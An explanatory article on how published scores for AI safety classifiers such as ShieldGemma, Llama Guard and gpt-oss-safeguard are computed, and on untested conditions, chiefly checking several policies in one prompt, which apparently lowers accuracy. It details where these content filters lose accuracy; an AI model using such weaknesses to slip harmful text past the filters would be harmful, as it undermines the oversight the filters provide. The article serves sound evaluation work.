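# Untested conditions in published evaluations of AI safety classifiers

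## What does a safety classifier's published score measure?

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels text as breaking or not breaking a content policy. Companies use safety classifiers to screen what people send to chatbots and other AI systems and what those systems write back. Many recent classifiers are themselves language models, and anyone can download several of these, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. The developers usually publish a paper or a model card (a short technical description that accompanies a released model) with scores on a few test sets. Each score is measured on a particular kind of text, using particular policies that are worded in a particular way and given to the classifier one at a time or together. People who download the model often use it under other conditions, where the published score may not reflect how well it performs.

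### From language model to classifier

A classifier can check the user's message before the AI system answers (input filtering), the answer before the user sees it (output filtering), or both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and AI systems mostly supply them. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the system says to steal one from the zoo, which breaks a rule against criminal planning. A classifier that judges answers generally also receives the user's message as context.

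A policy is the written rule that a classifier has to apply for one kind of harm. It names the harm and defines what is forbidden and what is allowed. For example, the sexual content policy in Google's *ShieldGemma model card* forbids references to sexual acts but permits medical terms and sex education. Two companies can both have a policy called "hate speech" and draw the line in different places. Human raters use the policy to write the answer key for scoring the classifier. In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three raters label each item and took the majority vote. So a score measures how well the classifier agrees with people who applied one written rule, rather than how well it detects harm in general.

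A language model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To turn it into a classifier, developers write a template, a fixed text with one slot for the policy and another for the text under judgement. The template ends with a question, whether the text violates the policy, and an instruction to start the answer with "Yes" or "No" (ShieldGemma's template has this form). The software then has no need to let the model write anything. It reads off the two numbers, called logits, that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

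$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

The sample code in Google's *shieldgemma-2b*, the download page for the smallest ShieldGemma model, fills the template with a harassment policy and a request for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you". The resulting score is 0.731, which the formula gives when the "Yes" logit is one unit higher than the "No" logit.

The last step is to apply a threshold, the score above which the classifier's output counts as a violation. Mozilla.ai distributes a software wrapper for ShieldGemma, and its documentation page, *ShieldGemma*, gives a default threshold of 0.5. With the same model and policy, the wrapper would flag the request for paraphrases at 0.5 but let it through at 0.8.

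The score of 0.731 is the share "Yes" receives of the combined probability of two words, and the formula ignores every other token the model might have produced. The score is therefore not necessarily the chance that the request breaks the policy. Only a comparison with labelled texts can show whether 73% of texts with that score do.

A safety classifier can have one threshold, several, or none. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a classifier that pools the likelihoods of different spellings of "Yes" and of "No" before comparing the two. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) uses "safe" and "unsafe" as the two candidate words, and contrasts this with guard models that output only a written label, which leaves the user no threshold to adjust. *PGuard* (2026) scores a text token by token while the AI system is still writing, and has separate thresholds for users' queries and the system's responses.

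### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 messages, and raters judged that 100 of them break a harassment policy and 900 do not. The classifier can flag a violating message (a true positive) or let it through (a false negative). It can also flag a harmless message (a false positive) or let it through (a true negative). The table gives invented counts for one classifier at three thresholds.

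| | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| False negatives | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| False positives | 180 | 40 | 10 |
| True negatives | 720 | 860 | 890 |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 120 messages, 80 of which broke the policy. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the policy, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violating messages that the classifier flagged, 80 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flagged, 40 out of 900, or about 4%. Even with this low rate, a third of the flagged messages were harmless, because harmless messages outnumber violating ones nine to one. Precision would be lower with a smaller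 share of violating messages.

Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier labelled correctly, would be 94% here. But a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%, and this is why papers on safety classifiers tend to report other measures. The commonest single figure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

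Google notes in its machine learning course that F1 stays near the lower of precision and recall when the two are far apart. At a threshold of 0.2, the classifier catches 95 of the 100 violations, but its F1 is only 0.51 because most of what it flags is harmless.

Every figure in the table belongs to one threshold. AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers them all: it takes the precision and recall at every possible threshold, plots one against the other and measures the area under the line. The usual way to compute it, which scikit-learn's *Precision-Recall* (a page in the manual of a widely used software library) calls average precision, goes through the thresholds from strict to lenient and weights the precision at each by the recall gained there:

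$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\, P_n$$

For the table's three thresholds and a fourth of zero, at which the classifier flags all 1,000 messages, the sum is 0.60 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.67 + 0.15 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.70. A real calculation would use every distinct score in the test set. A classifier that scored messages at random would get about 0.10, the share of violations in the set. If half the messages were violations, random scores would get 0.50, and 0.70 would be a much weaker result. Joining the points with straight lines gives a somewhat different area, according to scikit-learn, so two papers that both report AU-PRC may have computed different quantities.

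AU-PRC measures how well a classifier ranks violating messages above harmless ones, wherever the scores lie on the scale. It doesn't show which threshold to use, and a deployed filter needs one. Some papers also report the "optimal F1", the best F1 that any threshold yields on the test set. The optimal F1 in the table is 0.73, but a user can expect that result only with the threshold that produced it and messages similar to those in the test set.

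### One message, four set-ups

A user might ask a chatbot to write a note telling a neighbour that people of his religion are vermin and that somebody will break his legs if he does not move out. Under Google's policies this is both hate speech, because it dehumanises people for their religion, and harassment, which includes physical threats. The result a test records for this message depends on the test's set-up, and four similar-sounding terms need to be distinguished here.

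Binary classification asks only whether a message breaks any policy, so the correct label for a message that breaks several is a single "unsafe". Inan and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both compute a binary score by taking the highest of the classifier's scores for individual harms. Suppose a message contains hate speech and a threat that counts as harassment, and the classifier gives it 0.9 for hate speech and 0.2 for harassment. The binary score is 0.9, so the test records a correct "unsafe" and doesn't show that the classifier missed the threat. A classifier can therefore do well on a binary test even if it is poor at telling harms apart.

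One-vs-all scoring tests each harm type separately and counts items of every other harm type as harmless. If a message contains both hate speech and harassment, the tester first gives it to the classifier with only the hate speech policy, and "Yes" is correct. The tester then runs the message again with only the harassment policy, and whether "Yes" is correct depends on the answer key. If the raters marked both harms, "Yes" is a true positive. If the key allows only one label per message and the raters chose hate speech, the message counts as harmless in the harassment test and "Yes" is scored as a false positive. Inan and colleagues also describe a more lenient variant, "1-vs-benign", which leaves items of other harm types out of the count. They caution that it can give optimistic results because it may remove the hard cases. For example, a weak harassment classifier is likely to flag a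 hateful message with no threat in it, but 1-vs-benign would not count that error.

The message is also a multi-label item, meaning a text that breaks more than one policy. This depends on its content and the list of policies, not on the question put to the classifier. Google's list separates hate speech from harassment, so the message has two labels. Inan and colleagues' list has a single category for "Violence & Hate", so the same message would probably have one. Precision-recall curves only work for yes-or-no questions, so a tester with multi-label items must first split the results into one question per label. Each policy then has its own score, but the tester needs a separate measure, exact-match accuracy, to show how often the classifier got every label of a message right.

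A multi-policy prompt is a single call to the classifier that contains several policies. The tester might paste the hate speech and harassment policies into the template together and send the message once. If the question in the template is whether the message violates any of these policies, the classifier returns one probability of "Yes", without indicating which policy it refers to. If the template requires a list of violated policies, as Llama Guard's does, the classifier can answer "unsafe" and name hate speech, harassment or both. When a message violates both, an answer that names only one is half right. Multi-policy prompts are attractive because they need fewer runs of the model. Checking four policies takes one run per message instead of four.

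Multi-label items and multi-policy prompts are independent, though they are easy to confuse because both involve several policies. A harmless message can be checked with a multi-policy prompt, and a multi-label item can be checked with two single-policy prompts in turn. Developers could therefore fill a test set with multi-label items and never run a multi-policy prompt.

### Evaluation conditions and coverage gaps

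An evaluation condition is a setting under which a score was measured, such as the prompt template, the number of policies in the prompt, the type of input, the language, the data source or the threshold. The F1 of 0.73 in the table is for one wording of one harassment policy, with no other policy in the prompt and a threshold of 0.5. The test data were users' messages from one source, and a tenth of them were violations. Nobody has yet measured the score with any of these settings changed.

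No developer can test a classifier under every condition. Two templates, one policy or four, prompts or responses, ten languages and three data sources already make 240 combinations, without varying the threshold. A paper therefore shouldn't be criticised just because it leaves out some condition. A coverage gap is a condition that users can reasonably expect to encounter and for which the developers report no result. Deciding what users can reasonably expect takes some judgement. For a classifier meant for chatbots, a conversation of several turns clearly qualifies, while a message in Morse code hardly does. If the developers' own instructions invite a use, there is little doubt that it qualifies.

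A coverage gap differs from a false claim because every published figure may still be correct. If developers report an F1 of 0.73 and a careful rerun under the same conditions gives 0.55, the rerun casts doubt on the claim itself.

A gap is also different from a known weakness, which is poor or erratic performance that the developers have noticed and disclosed. Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how the user words the policy. Anyone who rewrites a policy has therefore been warned that the score may change, though Google gives no figure with the warning. Inan and colleagues instead disclose a gap. They trained Llama Guard on English examples and say that they cannot guarantee adequate performance in other languages, so a user with Portuguese traffic still does not know what to expect.

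With the hate speech and harassment policies in one prompt, a classifier might distinguish the two harms better than it does with one policy at a time, because it can compare the rules. It might also apply the first rule that fits and miss the other, or do exactly as well as it did with one policy. Knowing how the developers trained it can help predict which outcome is more likely, but the published score for single policies doesn't show which one a test would find.

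## What did the ShieldGemma paper leave untested, and how did users find out?

Google released ShieldGemma at the end of July 2024. Within about a month, users were asking on the model's discussion pages whether they could check several policies in one prompt. Some had already tried and got poor results. Google had not tested such prompts, and all of its published scores come from prompts with a single policy. A careful reader could work this out from the paper, but the model card's wording suggested otherwise.

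### How Google trained and tested the classifier

ShieldGemma comes in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, named for their billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper *ShieldGemma* defines six harms: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity and profanity. The developers trained the classifier on all six but report separate results only for the first four.

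Most of the data is synthetic. A language model, by default Google's Gemini, generated 50,000 user messages and 50,000 pairs of a user message and a chatbot's response. It then generated 20,000 more examples to add variety and difficulty. The developers also took 14,000 examples from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. From this pool they picked 15,000 texts for human raters to label, favouring those for which an earlier Gemma model's predictions about policy violations were uncertain. They used 10,500 of these for training and 4,500 for the test.

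Each training prompt contains one policy. The hate speech prompt gives the user's message, then the line "Our safety principle is defined in the below", then a bullet point with the hate speech rule, and then the question of whether the message violates "the above principle". For other harms, the developers substituted a different rule. The model learned to answer "Yes" or "No" about whichever rule was in the prompt.

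The raters judged 2,671 of the 4,500 test items harmless. They marked 895 as hate speech, 383 as dangerous, 360 as sexually explicit, 239 as harassment, 70 as violence and 40 as obscenity. These harm labels add up to 1,987, although only 1,829 items are harmful, because 141 items have more than one label, mostly two. The developers mention these 141 items as a complication for predicting individual harms and give no separate results for them. They ran them through the same one-policy template as every other item, so the items don't test how the classifier handles several policies at once.

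### Where the scores come from

The model judges a text under each policy in a separate prompt, so the policies never appear together. The software then takes the highest of the probabilities for the individual harms as the text's overall score, which is the binary score from the previous section.

The table gives the main results, with the optimal F1 first and AU-PRC second. (The optimal F1 has a problem of its own, which a later section takes up.)

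| Test set | Policies, one per prompt | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's user messages | Google's | 0.825 / 0.887 | 0.828 / 0.894 | 0.830 / 0.883 |
| Google's chatbot responses | Google's | 0.743 / 0.802 | 0.753 / 0.817 | 0.758 / 0.806 |
| OpenAI Moderation | OpenAI's | 0.812 / 0.887 | 0.821 / 0.907 | 0.805 / 0.886 |
| ToxicChat | Google's | 0.704 / 0.778 | 0.694 / 0.782 | 0.729 / 0.811 |

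ShieldGemma does far better than chance on Google's own test data, where about 41% of the items break a policy and random scores would therefore give an AU-PRC of roughly 0.41. On the two public datasets, the 9B model's AU-PRC is on average 10.8 percentage points above that of the first Llama Guard. The developers' statement that all their models outperform all the others is slightly too strong, since WildGuard, another open classifier, has an F1 of 0.708 on ToxicChat, higher than both the 2B and the 9B ShieldGemma models.

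The ShieldGemma paper did test one condition that differs from training. The OpenAI Moderation set has 1,680 texts labeled for eight categories, some of which Google's policies do not cover, such as self-harm. For this set, the paper replaced Google's policies with OpenAI's definitions, and the scores were about as high as on Google's own user messages. This is decent evidence that the classifier can apply someone else's rules when it gets them one at a time.

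The report also gives results for individual harms, scored one-vs-all. ShieldGemma beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on all four by a wide margin. The developers attribute part of this to GPT-4's trouble in telling harms apart, because it also classified 76% of the hate speech items as harassment. A text can be both, but at most 141 of the 895 hate speech items (16%) have a second label of any kind, so most of these harassment verdicts were wrong by the raters' labels. The developers concede that the comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, since it had no training on similar data.

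ShieldGemma's advantage here is in separating harms when each prompt names only one. If a prompt included both the hate speech and harassment rules, the model would have to distinguish between them, which it was not trained to do.

### What a careful reader could have inferred

The ShieldGemma paper lists five limitations. Swapping one identity group for another may change the verdict. Performance on other datasets needs more experiments. The models may miss harms that are implicit in a cultural context, and may be too strict when they filter a chatbot's responses. As language models, they can also produce unsafe text if somebody chats with them. None of these limitations concerns the number of policies. The last comes closest, because the paper adds that the output is restricted to "Yes" or "No" when the user has configured the prompt correctly, but it doesn't explain what a correct configuration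 is.

The model card is more misleading. In it, Google describes the input as a text string that includes "a set of policies" and the output as a verdict on whether the text violates "the provided policies". The sample prompt contains only one policy, but it is marked with an asterisk like a list item and follows an opening line about "the defined safety policies". A user could reasonably have read this as permission to add a second policy. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, copied the phrase "a set of policies" into its own card.

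Other details on the card support the narrower reading. The question at the end of the template is about one principle, and Google's sample code passes the rule to the model through an argument called `guideline`, in the singular. Google's warning about sensitivity to the wording of a policy doesn't cover multi-policy prompts, since a user can combine several policies in one prompt without changing Google's wording.

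A close reading of the report shows that neither the overall scores nor the one-vs-all scores come from a multi-policy prompt. ShieldGemma gives one probability per prompt, and the developers took the highest probability over all harms, so they must have used a separate prompt for each harm. Somebody who reads only the model card cannot work this out, because Google reprints the table of scores there without explaining how it formed the overall verdict. Even the full report gives no way to infer how well a multi-policy prompt would work. The classifier had worked with OpenAI's unfamiliar rules, so there was some reason to hope that it would work with four familiar ones in a single prompt.

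### The discussion threads

Google distributes the models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and discuss each one on a public page. One of the first users to ask about checking several policies together was gaussfer, in the thread *Check for all the policies at once* on the 9B model's page, which Hugging Face's list of discussions dates to about August 2024. The user wrote that the classifier did "a fantastic job" with a specific policy but that putting all the policies into the prompt did not work, and asked if there was another way. A member of Google's staff replied that several policies make the context (the whole text the model has to process) longer, which can significantly degrade performance, and advised checking one policy at a time.

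In a second thread, *Checking multiple policy rules*, on the 2B model's page, AmenRa asked whether the model could check several rules in a single pass. Google's staff answered that they had trained and evaluated ShieldGemma for one policy per call and recommended using it that way. They added that "prompts are fungible", presumably meaning that users are free to change them, and that they would be interested in any community evidence on prompts with several policies.

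A follow-up post gave brief evidence, describing the model as very good with one policy and very poor with several. It asked how to format the prompt to improve this. Google's staff had no recommendation and repeated that they did not expect the model to perform well with several policies. Another post then asked Google to state on the model card that users should apply only one policy at a time. Its writer had found nothing about this in the paper or on the card. The writer's team had learned of it only when a member noticed that multiple policies caused "a dramatic drop", which the team then investigated and confirmed.

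Nobody in either thread published a number, named a test set, measure or threshold, or showed the prompts. "It doesn't work" may mean that the classifier missed violations or flagged harmless messages. It may also mean only that a bare "Yes" did not tell gaussfer which policy the text had broken, which would be a complaint about the form of the answer. People for whom multi-policy prompts worked well had little reason to post. Still, the complaints all suggest that these prompts reduce performance, they concern two sizes of the model, and one team had looked into the matter before posting. A drop in performance is therefore likely, but F1 could fall by five points or by fifty. Google's staff apparently did not know how large the drop was either, since they gave only an expectation based on how they had trained the model, not a measurement. Researchers have since measured such losses in other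 models, as the next section describes.

The developers did publish the template, which shows one principle. They also answered the questions, recommended a safe way to use the model and asked for data that might have proved them wrong. Nobody in the threads disputed the published scores for single policies.

The developers had also changed the model cards when a user found something missing. In another thread, *Policy rules definition*, AmenRa wrote that the report and the card gave only the hate speech rule, and asked where to find the others. The report defines all six harms, but it shows only the hate speech rule in the form used in the prompt. Ryan Mullins, one of the developers, added the policy texts to the cards of all three models. A copy of Google's *Model Page* from 1 September 2024 already has them.

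The added texts don't include everything needed to reproduce the scores. They cover four harms, but the developers used six for ToxicChat, so the exact wording of the violence and obscenity rules is still missing. The card also now has two versions of the hate speech rule. The one in the sample prompt names eight grounds, including race, religion and caste. The one in the list of guidelines adds age, veteran status and "any other protected status", and expressly allows positive references to a protected group. A message that demeans army veterans therefore breaks only the longer rule. ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to the wording of a policy, so it matters which version produced the published scores, but neither the report nor the card specifies this.

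### Two explanations for the drop

Google's staff gave two different reasons for advising against multi-policy prompts. They told gaussfer that the longer context was the problem, and they told AmenRa that the model had been trained with one policy at a time. Both could be true, but they lead to different predictions. If length is the cause, the model should do worse on long messages even under a single policy, and shorter policies should help. If training is the cause, length makes little difference, and the remedy is to train the model on prompts with several policies.

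The first explanation seems too weak to account for a dramatic drop. Google's four policies together come to fewer than 200 words, and the developers trained the model with a maximum length of about 8,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Checking a two-page essay against one policy takes a much longer prompt than checking a one-line message against all four. However, if most training texts were short compared with that maximum, even an extra 150 words might make the prompt longer than the model had learned to handle.

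The wording of Google's template may also contribute to the loss, though this did not come up in the threads. If a user pastes in four policies and changes nothing else, the final question still refers to "the above principle", which could mean all four policies or only the last one. If so, asking whether the message violates any of the principles above might reduce the loss.

Four runs over the same messages could separate these explanations: (1) one policy, (2) one policy plus irrelevant text as long as three more policies, (3) four policies with the original question, and (4) four policies with the question in the plural. Worse performance in the second run would suggest that length is a cause, and a recovery in the fourth would suggest that the wording of the question is. If the second run held up and both runs with four policies did badly, the training would be the most likely cause.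 None of the participants reported running this test. The cause matters because a user can rewrite a question in a minute but needs data and computing power to retrain a model.

### Where the warning appears now

Google gives the kind of warning the user requested in its tutorial *Evaluating content safety with ShieldGemma and Hugging Face Transformers*, last updated in January 2026. Google says there that it trained ShieldGemma to classify only one harm type at a time, and that users need a separate call for each harm. The same warning is in *Evaluating content safety with ShieldGemma and Keras*, Google's parallel tutorial for another software library. Neither tutorial shows when Google added the warning.

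In June 2026, neither the ShieldGemma card on Google's own site nor Google's 2B card on Hugging Face had a warning against using several policies in one prompt, and Google's 9B card had none on 8 September 2026. All three still had the phrase "a set of policies". The wording is clearer for ShieldGemma 2, a later model that checks images. Google describes its output as labels "per policy", and the template has a single slot, marked "policy", followed by a question about "the above policy". This card has no explicit warning either, but a user would have to ignore the template to enter several policies.

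The tutorials also contain a second restriction that is absent from the cards. Google advises users to write their own policies into the prompt only with models larger than 2B. There is little sign of this limit in the published scores, where the 2B model had an AU-PRC of 0.887 and the 27B model 0.886 with OpenAI's definitions in the prompt. Google may have had other evidence, or OpenAI's categories may have been similar enough to Google's to make the test easy. A user who chose the 2B model for a custom policy because of these scores would have gone against Google's advice.

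Many people get ShieldGemma through other companies' software, and what they learn about the limit depends on the company. Guardrails AI, which sells tools for checking the output of language models, offers a ready-made filter based on the 2B model. In the filter's documentation, *Shield Gemma* (2024), the company tells users that multiple policies are "not officially supported" and recommends one at a time. It links to the forum thread that AmenRa started as its source. The model card does not mention the restriction. The setting in which users choose the rule is nonetheless called `policies` and takes a list.

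Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, supplies ShieldGemma with a default template that puts the dangerous content and harassment policies one after the other into the same prompt. Users therefore get a multi-policy prompt without having asked for one, and they cannot know this unless they open the template. Ollama's page for the model shows a count of 864,400, presumably downloads. The 2B version listed there is also compressed, which is another difference from the conditions of Google's tests.

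On the same page, Ollama gives an example in which a chatbot, asked how to adopt a llama, suggests stealing one from the zoo. The classifier answers "Yes", meaning that the reply violates policy, but none of Google's four policies mentions theft. The model may have applied the rule on dangerous content, which covers harm to others, too broadly, or the combined prompt may have made it more likely to answer "Yes" to anything objectionable. A user cannot tell which happened because the classifier gives a single answer for several policies.

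## What happens when several policies are checked in one prompt?

The users who complained about ShieldGemma published no figures. In the same year, a different team at Google reported that general language models lost between 2 and 14 points of accuracy when given four policies in one prompt. OpenAI, the American bank Capital One and several university groups have since tested safety classifiers on lists of policies. Most of these tests suggest some loss of accuracy, but they count errors too differently for their scores to be compared directly.

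### Google's test with 40 clauses

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested whether language models could take over part of the work of the people who review comments for Google. They had 10,000 comments that raters had found to break each of four policies, and another 10,000 that broke none. They used two general models from Google's PaLM 2 family, text-bison and the larger text-unicorn. First they gave each model one policy at a time and asked for a "Yes" or "No". Then they put all four policies, 40 clauses in total, into a single prompt and ran the same comments again. The table gives the accuracy with separate prompts and with the combined prompt, with the policies listed in the order they appeared in the combined prompt.

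| Policy | text-bison, alone → together | text-unicorn, alone → together |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89.8% → 86.3% | 90.1% → 87.5% |
| Harassment | 83.7% → 81.1% | 87.2% → 85.0% |
| Violent extremism | 80.7% → 77.3% | 88.1% → 79.0% |
| Election misinformation | 96.1% → 85.2% | 98.3% → 84.6% |

Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 2.2 to 13.7 points. It fell most for election misinformation in both models, and Thomas and colleagues think this is likely because that policy came last in the prompt. They didn't test other orders, so this is a conjecture. Part of the fall also has a simpler explanation.

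The combined prompt returned a single "Yes" or "No" for all four policies. The four tests also shared the same 10,000 harmless comments, so a harmless comment mistaken for harassment counted as an error in the election test too. With separate prompts, text-unicorn had wrongly flagged 1.8% of these comments for election misinformation and 19.3% for harassment. If the combined prompt flagged exactly the harmless comments that the harassment prompt had flagged, and caught every piece of election misinformation, its accuracy in the election test would be the average of 100% and 80.7%, or about 90.4%. That is about 8 points below the original 98.3%, so more than half of the 13.7-point fall could occur even if the model applied the election policy as well as before.

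Comparing recall between policies removes the effect of the shared false positives. Accuracy here is the average of recall and the share of harmless comments that the model let through. In the combined prompt that share is the same for every policy, so any difference in accuracy between two policies must come from recall. With separate prompts, text-unicorn caught slightly more of the election misinformation than of the hate speech (98.4% against 96.6%). In the combined prompt it caught 5.8 points less, so election misinformation lost almost 8 points relative to hate speech. Violent extremism, in third place, lost 7 points relative to hate speech, and harassment, in second place, lost 2. This fits the conjecture about position fairly well. In text-bison, however, election misinformation lost only about 3 points relative to hate speech, and violent extremism gained 9. Position may have mattered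 for text-unicorn, the larger model, but the text-bison results give little support for a general rule.

The published significance figures, which come from McNemar's test for paired results, are inconclusive. The p-value given for text-unicorn's 9-point fall on violent extremism is 0.023, but a fall that large across 20,000 comments would produce a far smaller value, so the figure is probably a misprint.

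PaLM 2 is several generations old, and neither model was specifically trained as a safety classifier. The study is still useful because it tested the same texts with the policies checked separately and together in one prompt, which most later tests did not do.

### Scoring several labels at once

If a classifier gives a verdict for every policy instead of a single "Yes", the tester has to combine many verdicts per text into one score, and can do so in several ways. As an invented example, suppose a classifier judges 100 messages under three policies.

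| | Harassment | Hate speech | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that break the policy | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| True positives | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| False positives | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| False negatives | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The last row gives the per-label F1, which is the most informative result and takes up the most space. Macro F1 is the plain average of the three values, 0.63. It gives a rare policy as much weight as a common one, so the poor result for dangerous content drags it down. Micro F1 first adds up the counts over all policies:

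$$F_1^{\text{micro}} = \frac{2\sum_k TP_k}{2\sum_k TP_k + \sum_k FP_k + \sum_k FN_k} = \frac{120}{120 + 12 + 15} \approx 0.82$$

Harassment dominates this figure because most violations are harassment. Weighted F1, which averages the per-label values in proportion to each label's number of violations, is 0.81. A developer could therefore truthfully report 0.82 for a classifier that misses four out of five dangerous messages.

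Exact-match accuracy is the share of messages for which all three labels are right. The classifier made 27 errors in 300 decisions, so it was right 91% of the time. Exact-match accuracy can't be calculated from the per-label error counts alone, because it also depends on how many errors fall on the same messages. If each error fell on a different message, 27 messages would have a wrong label and exact-match accuracy would be 73%. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, only 12 messages would be affected and it would be 88%. Under this measure, an answer that names one of two broken policies gets no more credit than an answer that names neither.

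"Macro F1" can also mean an average over the harmful and harmless classes, rather than over policies. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small classifier for several safety tasks, reports macro F1 in this sense for all its benchmarks, so these scores don't measure performance on separate policies. One benchmark, Aegis 2.0, has texts that can carry several harm labels, but *GLiGuard* follows earlier work in reducing these labels to a single harmful-or-harmless verdict.

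Other papers keep more of the detail. *Opir* (2026) describes an evaluation script that computes micro, macro and weighted F1 for multi-label categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 texts drawn from Aegis 2.0 and eight other datasets and relabelled under 15 categories. Some texts belong to more than one category. *AdaGuard* (2026) sets the harder goal of finding every rule that an AI agent's behaviour broke.

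*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a binary score can hide many errors in choosing the category, even when each text has only one. On four datasets, GPT-5 told safe from unsafe texts correctly 85% of the time and chose the right category 75% of the time. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini scored 75% and 63%. The prompts listed several policies, but the task allows only one category per text. If a text broke two policies, even a perfect model could name only one of them.

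### OpenAI's multi-policy test

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open classifier in two sizes that reasons in writing about the user's policy before it gives a label. OpenAI tested it with several policies in one prompt, and its *Technical Report* (2025) gives exact-match accuracy on an internal test set for both sizes and four other models. The calculation behind the table's last three columns is explained below.

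| Model | Exact match | Per policy, if 5 | If 10 | If 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal classifier) | 52.2% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no safeguard training) | 32.5% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-20b (no safeguard training) | 32.1% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

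A score of 46.3% looks alarming beside the F1 of 82.9% that both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard reach on OpenAI's public moderation dataset. But the two figures measure different things, and exact match necessarily falls as policies are added. If the classifier judges each policy correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent and equally frequent for all *K* policies, then the exact match *E* and the accuracy per policy are

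$$E = a^K, \qquad a = E^{1/K}$$

With five policies, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy, and with twenty, 96%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the published figure could come from a mediocre classifier or a fairly good one.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A text full of slang or irony will probably mislead the classifier on several policies at once, which makes the accuracy per policy lower than the table suggests. However the errors are distributed, the average accuracy per policy can't exceed 1 − 0.537/*K*, because at least one label was wrong in 53.7% of the texts. That limit is 89% for five policies and 97% for twenty. Even accuracy of 90% or more may mean little if most of the correct labels are "no violation".

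The report also lacks results for the same texts with one policy per prompt. Without them, readers can't tell how many of the failures come from combining the policies and how many would have occurred anyway. It is also unclear how many texts broke no policy. If 40% of them were harmless, a program that always answered "no violation" would score 40% exact match, close to gpt-5-thinking's score.

The models' ranking is more informative than their scores, because all six were evaluated on the same test. Safeguard training raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller model's by 11.5. OpenAI gives no sample size for this test, so the 0.4-point gap between the smaller safeguard model and gpt-5-thinking may well be due to chance.

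OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the non-profit ROOST, says the model can apply several policies at once if they are all in the prompt. It warns that extra policies cause "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" and recommends experimenting with adding and removing them. It gives no figure for the loss, although the warning is presumably based on some comparison. The separate technical report does not list this loss among the classifier's limitations, which it gives as its cost and the better results of classifiers trained on large labelled datasets.

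### Tests on longer lists of rules

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on policies made up of many rules, such as a ban on offering refunds. Their test set has 543 conversations, with policies of 1 to 91 rules (median 10). The classifier has to decide whether the chatbot broke any rule in the policy. Qwen3, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, was less accurate on policies with more than 40 rules than on policies with a single rule. But the conversations differed between policies, so those paired with long policies may also have been harder to judge.

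Hoover and colleagues labeled their training data by having GPT-4o judge each rule separately, reasoning that general models do best with one rule at a time. They then asked the tested models to judge all the rules together, in effect treating the separate verdicts as the correct answers. This makes sense only if separate calls are more reliable. A check by three human annotators gives the labels some support, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.85 out of 1 (Cohen's kappa).

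The same paper reports an F1 of 13.1% for the older Llama Guard 3 on this test set. The testers put the whole policy into one custom category called "Policy Violations". The test therefore combined an unfamiliar prompt, unfamiliar rules and long conversations, so the low score can't be attributed to the number of rules alone.

Capital One's researchers have since built a classifier that returns a separate verdict for each policy in the prompt. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, October 2026) tested it on 12,291 texts with an average of 6.6 policies each. (The paper on agents mentioned above describes a different classifier with the same name.) The version based on Google's Gemma 4 had an F1 of 88.2% for judging whether a text broke any policy and 80.1% for its verdicts on individual policies. The two scores may be averaged differently, so the 8-point gap is only a rough guide. Some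 gap is to be expected, because the overall verdict can be right even when the classifier picks the wrong policy.

For competing classifiers, Kazemi Rad and colleagues report only the overall verdict, since most of these return nothing else. On the same texts, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored up to 86.7%, DynaGuard 79.6% and ShieldGemma 71.2%. Google advises running ShieldGemma once for each policy, but its average of 1.0 output token per text suggests that the testers ran it only once per text. If so, its last place is weak evidence of how it would perform when used as intended.

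This test's answer key has a weakness that DynaGuard's does not. A language model wrote the reference verdicts with all of a text's policies in its prompt, though it was instructed to treat each policy in isolation. If models tend to confuse policies in a long prompt, the key could therefore contain the same kind of error. A second model checked the verdicts, and one human annotator agreed with its assessments in 93% of 82 cases, which is reassuring but limited evidence. The paper also doesn't compare these results with those from checking one policy per prompt, or break them down by the number of policies.

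### Why accuracy might fall

The ShieldGemma threads offered two explanations: a model's training on single policies and the length of the prompt. Later tests provide more evidence on both and add a few other explanations.

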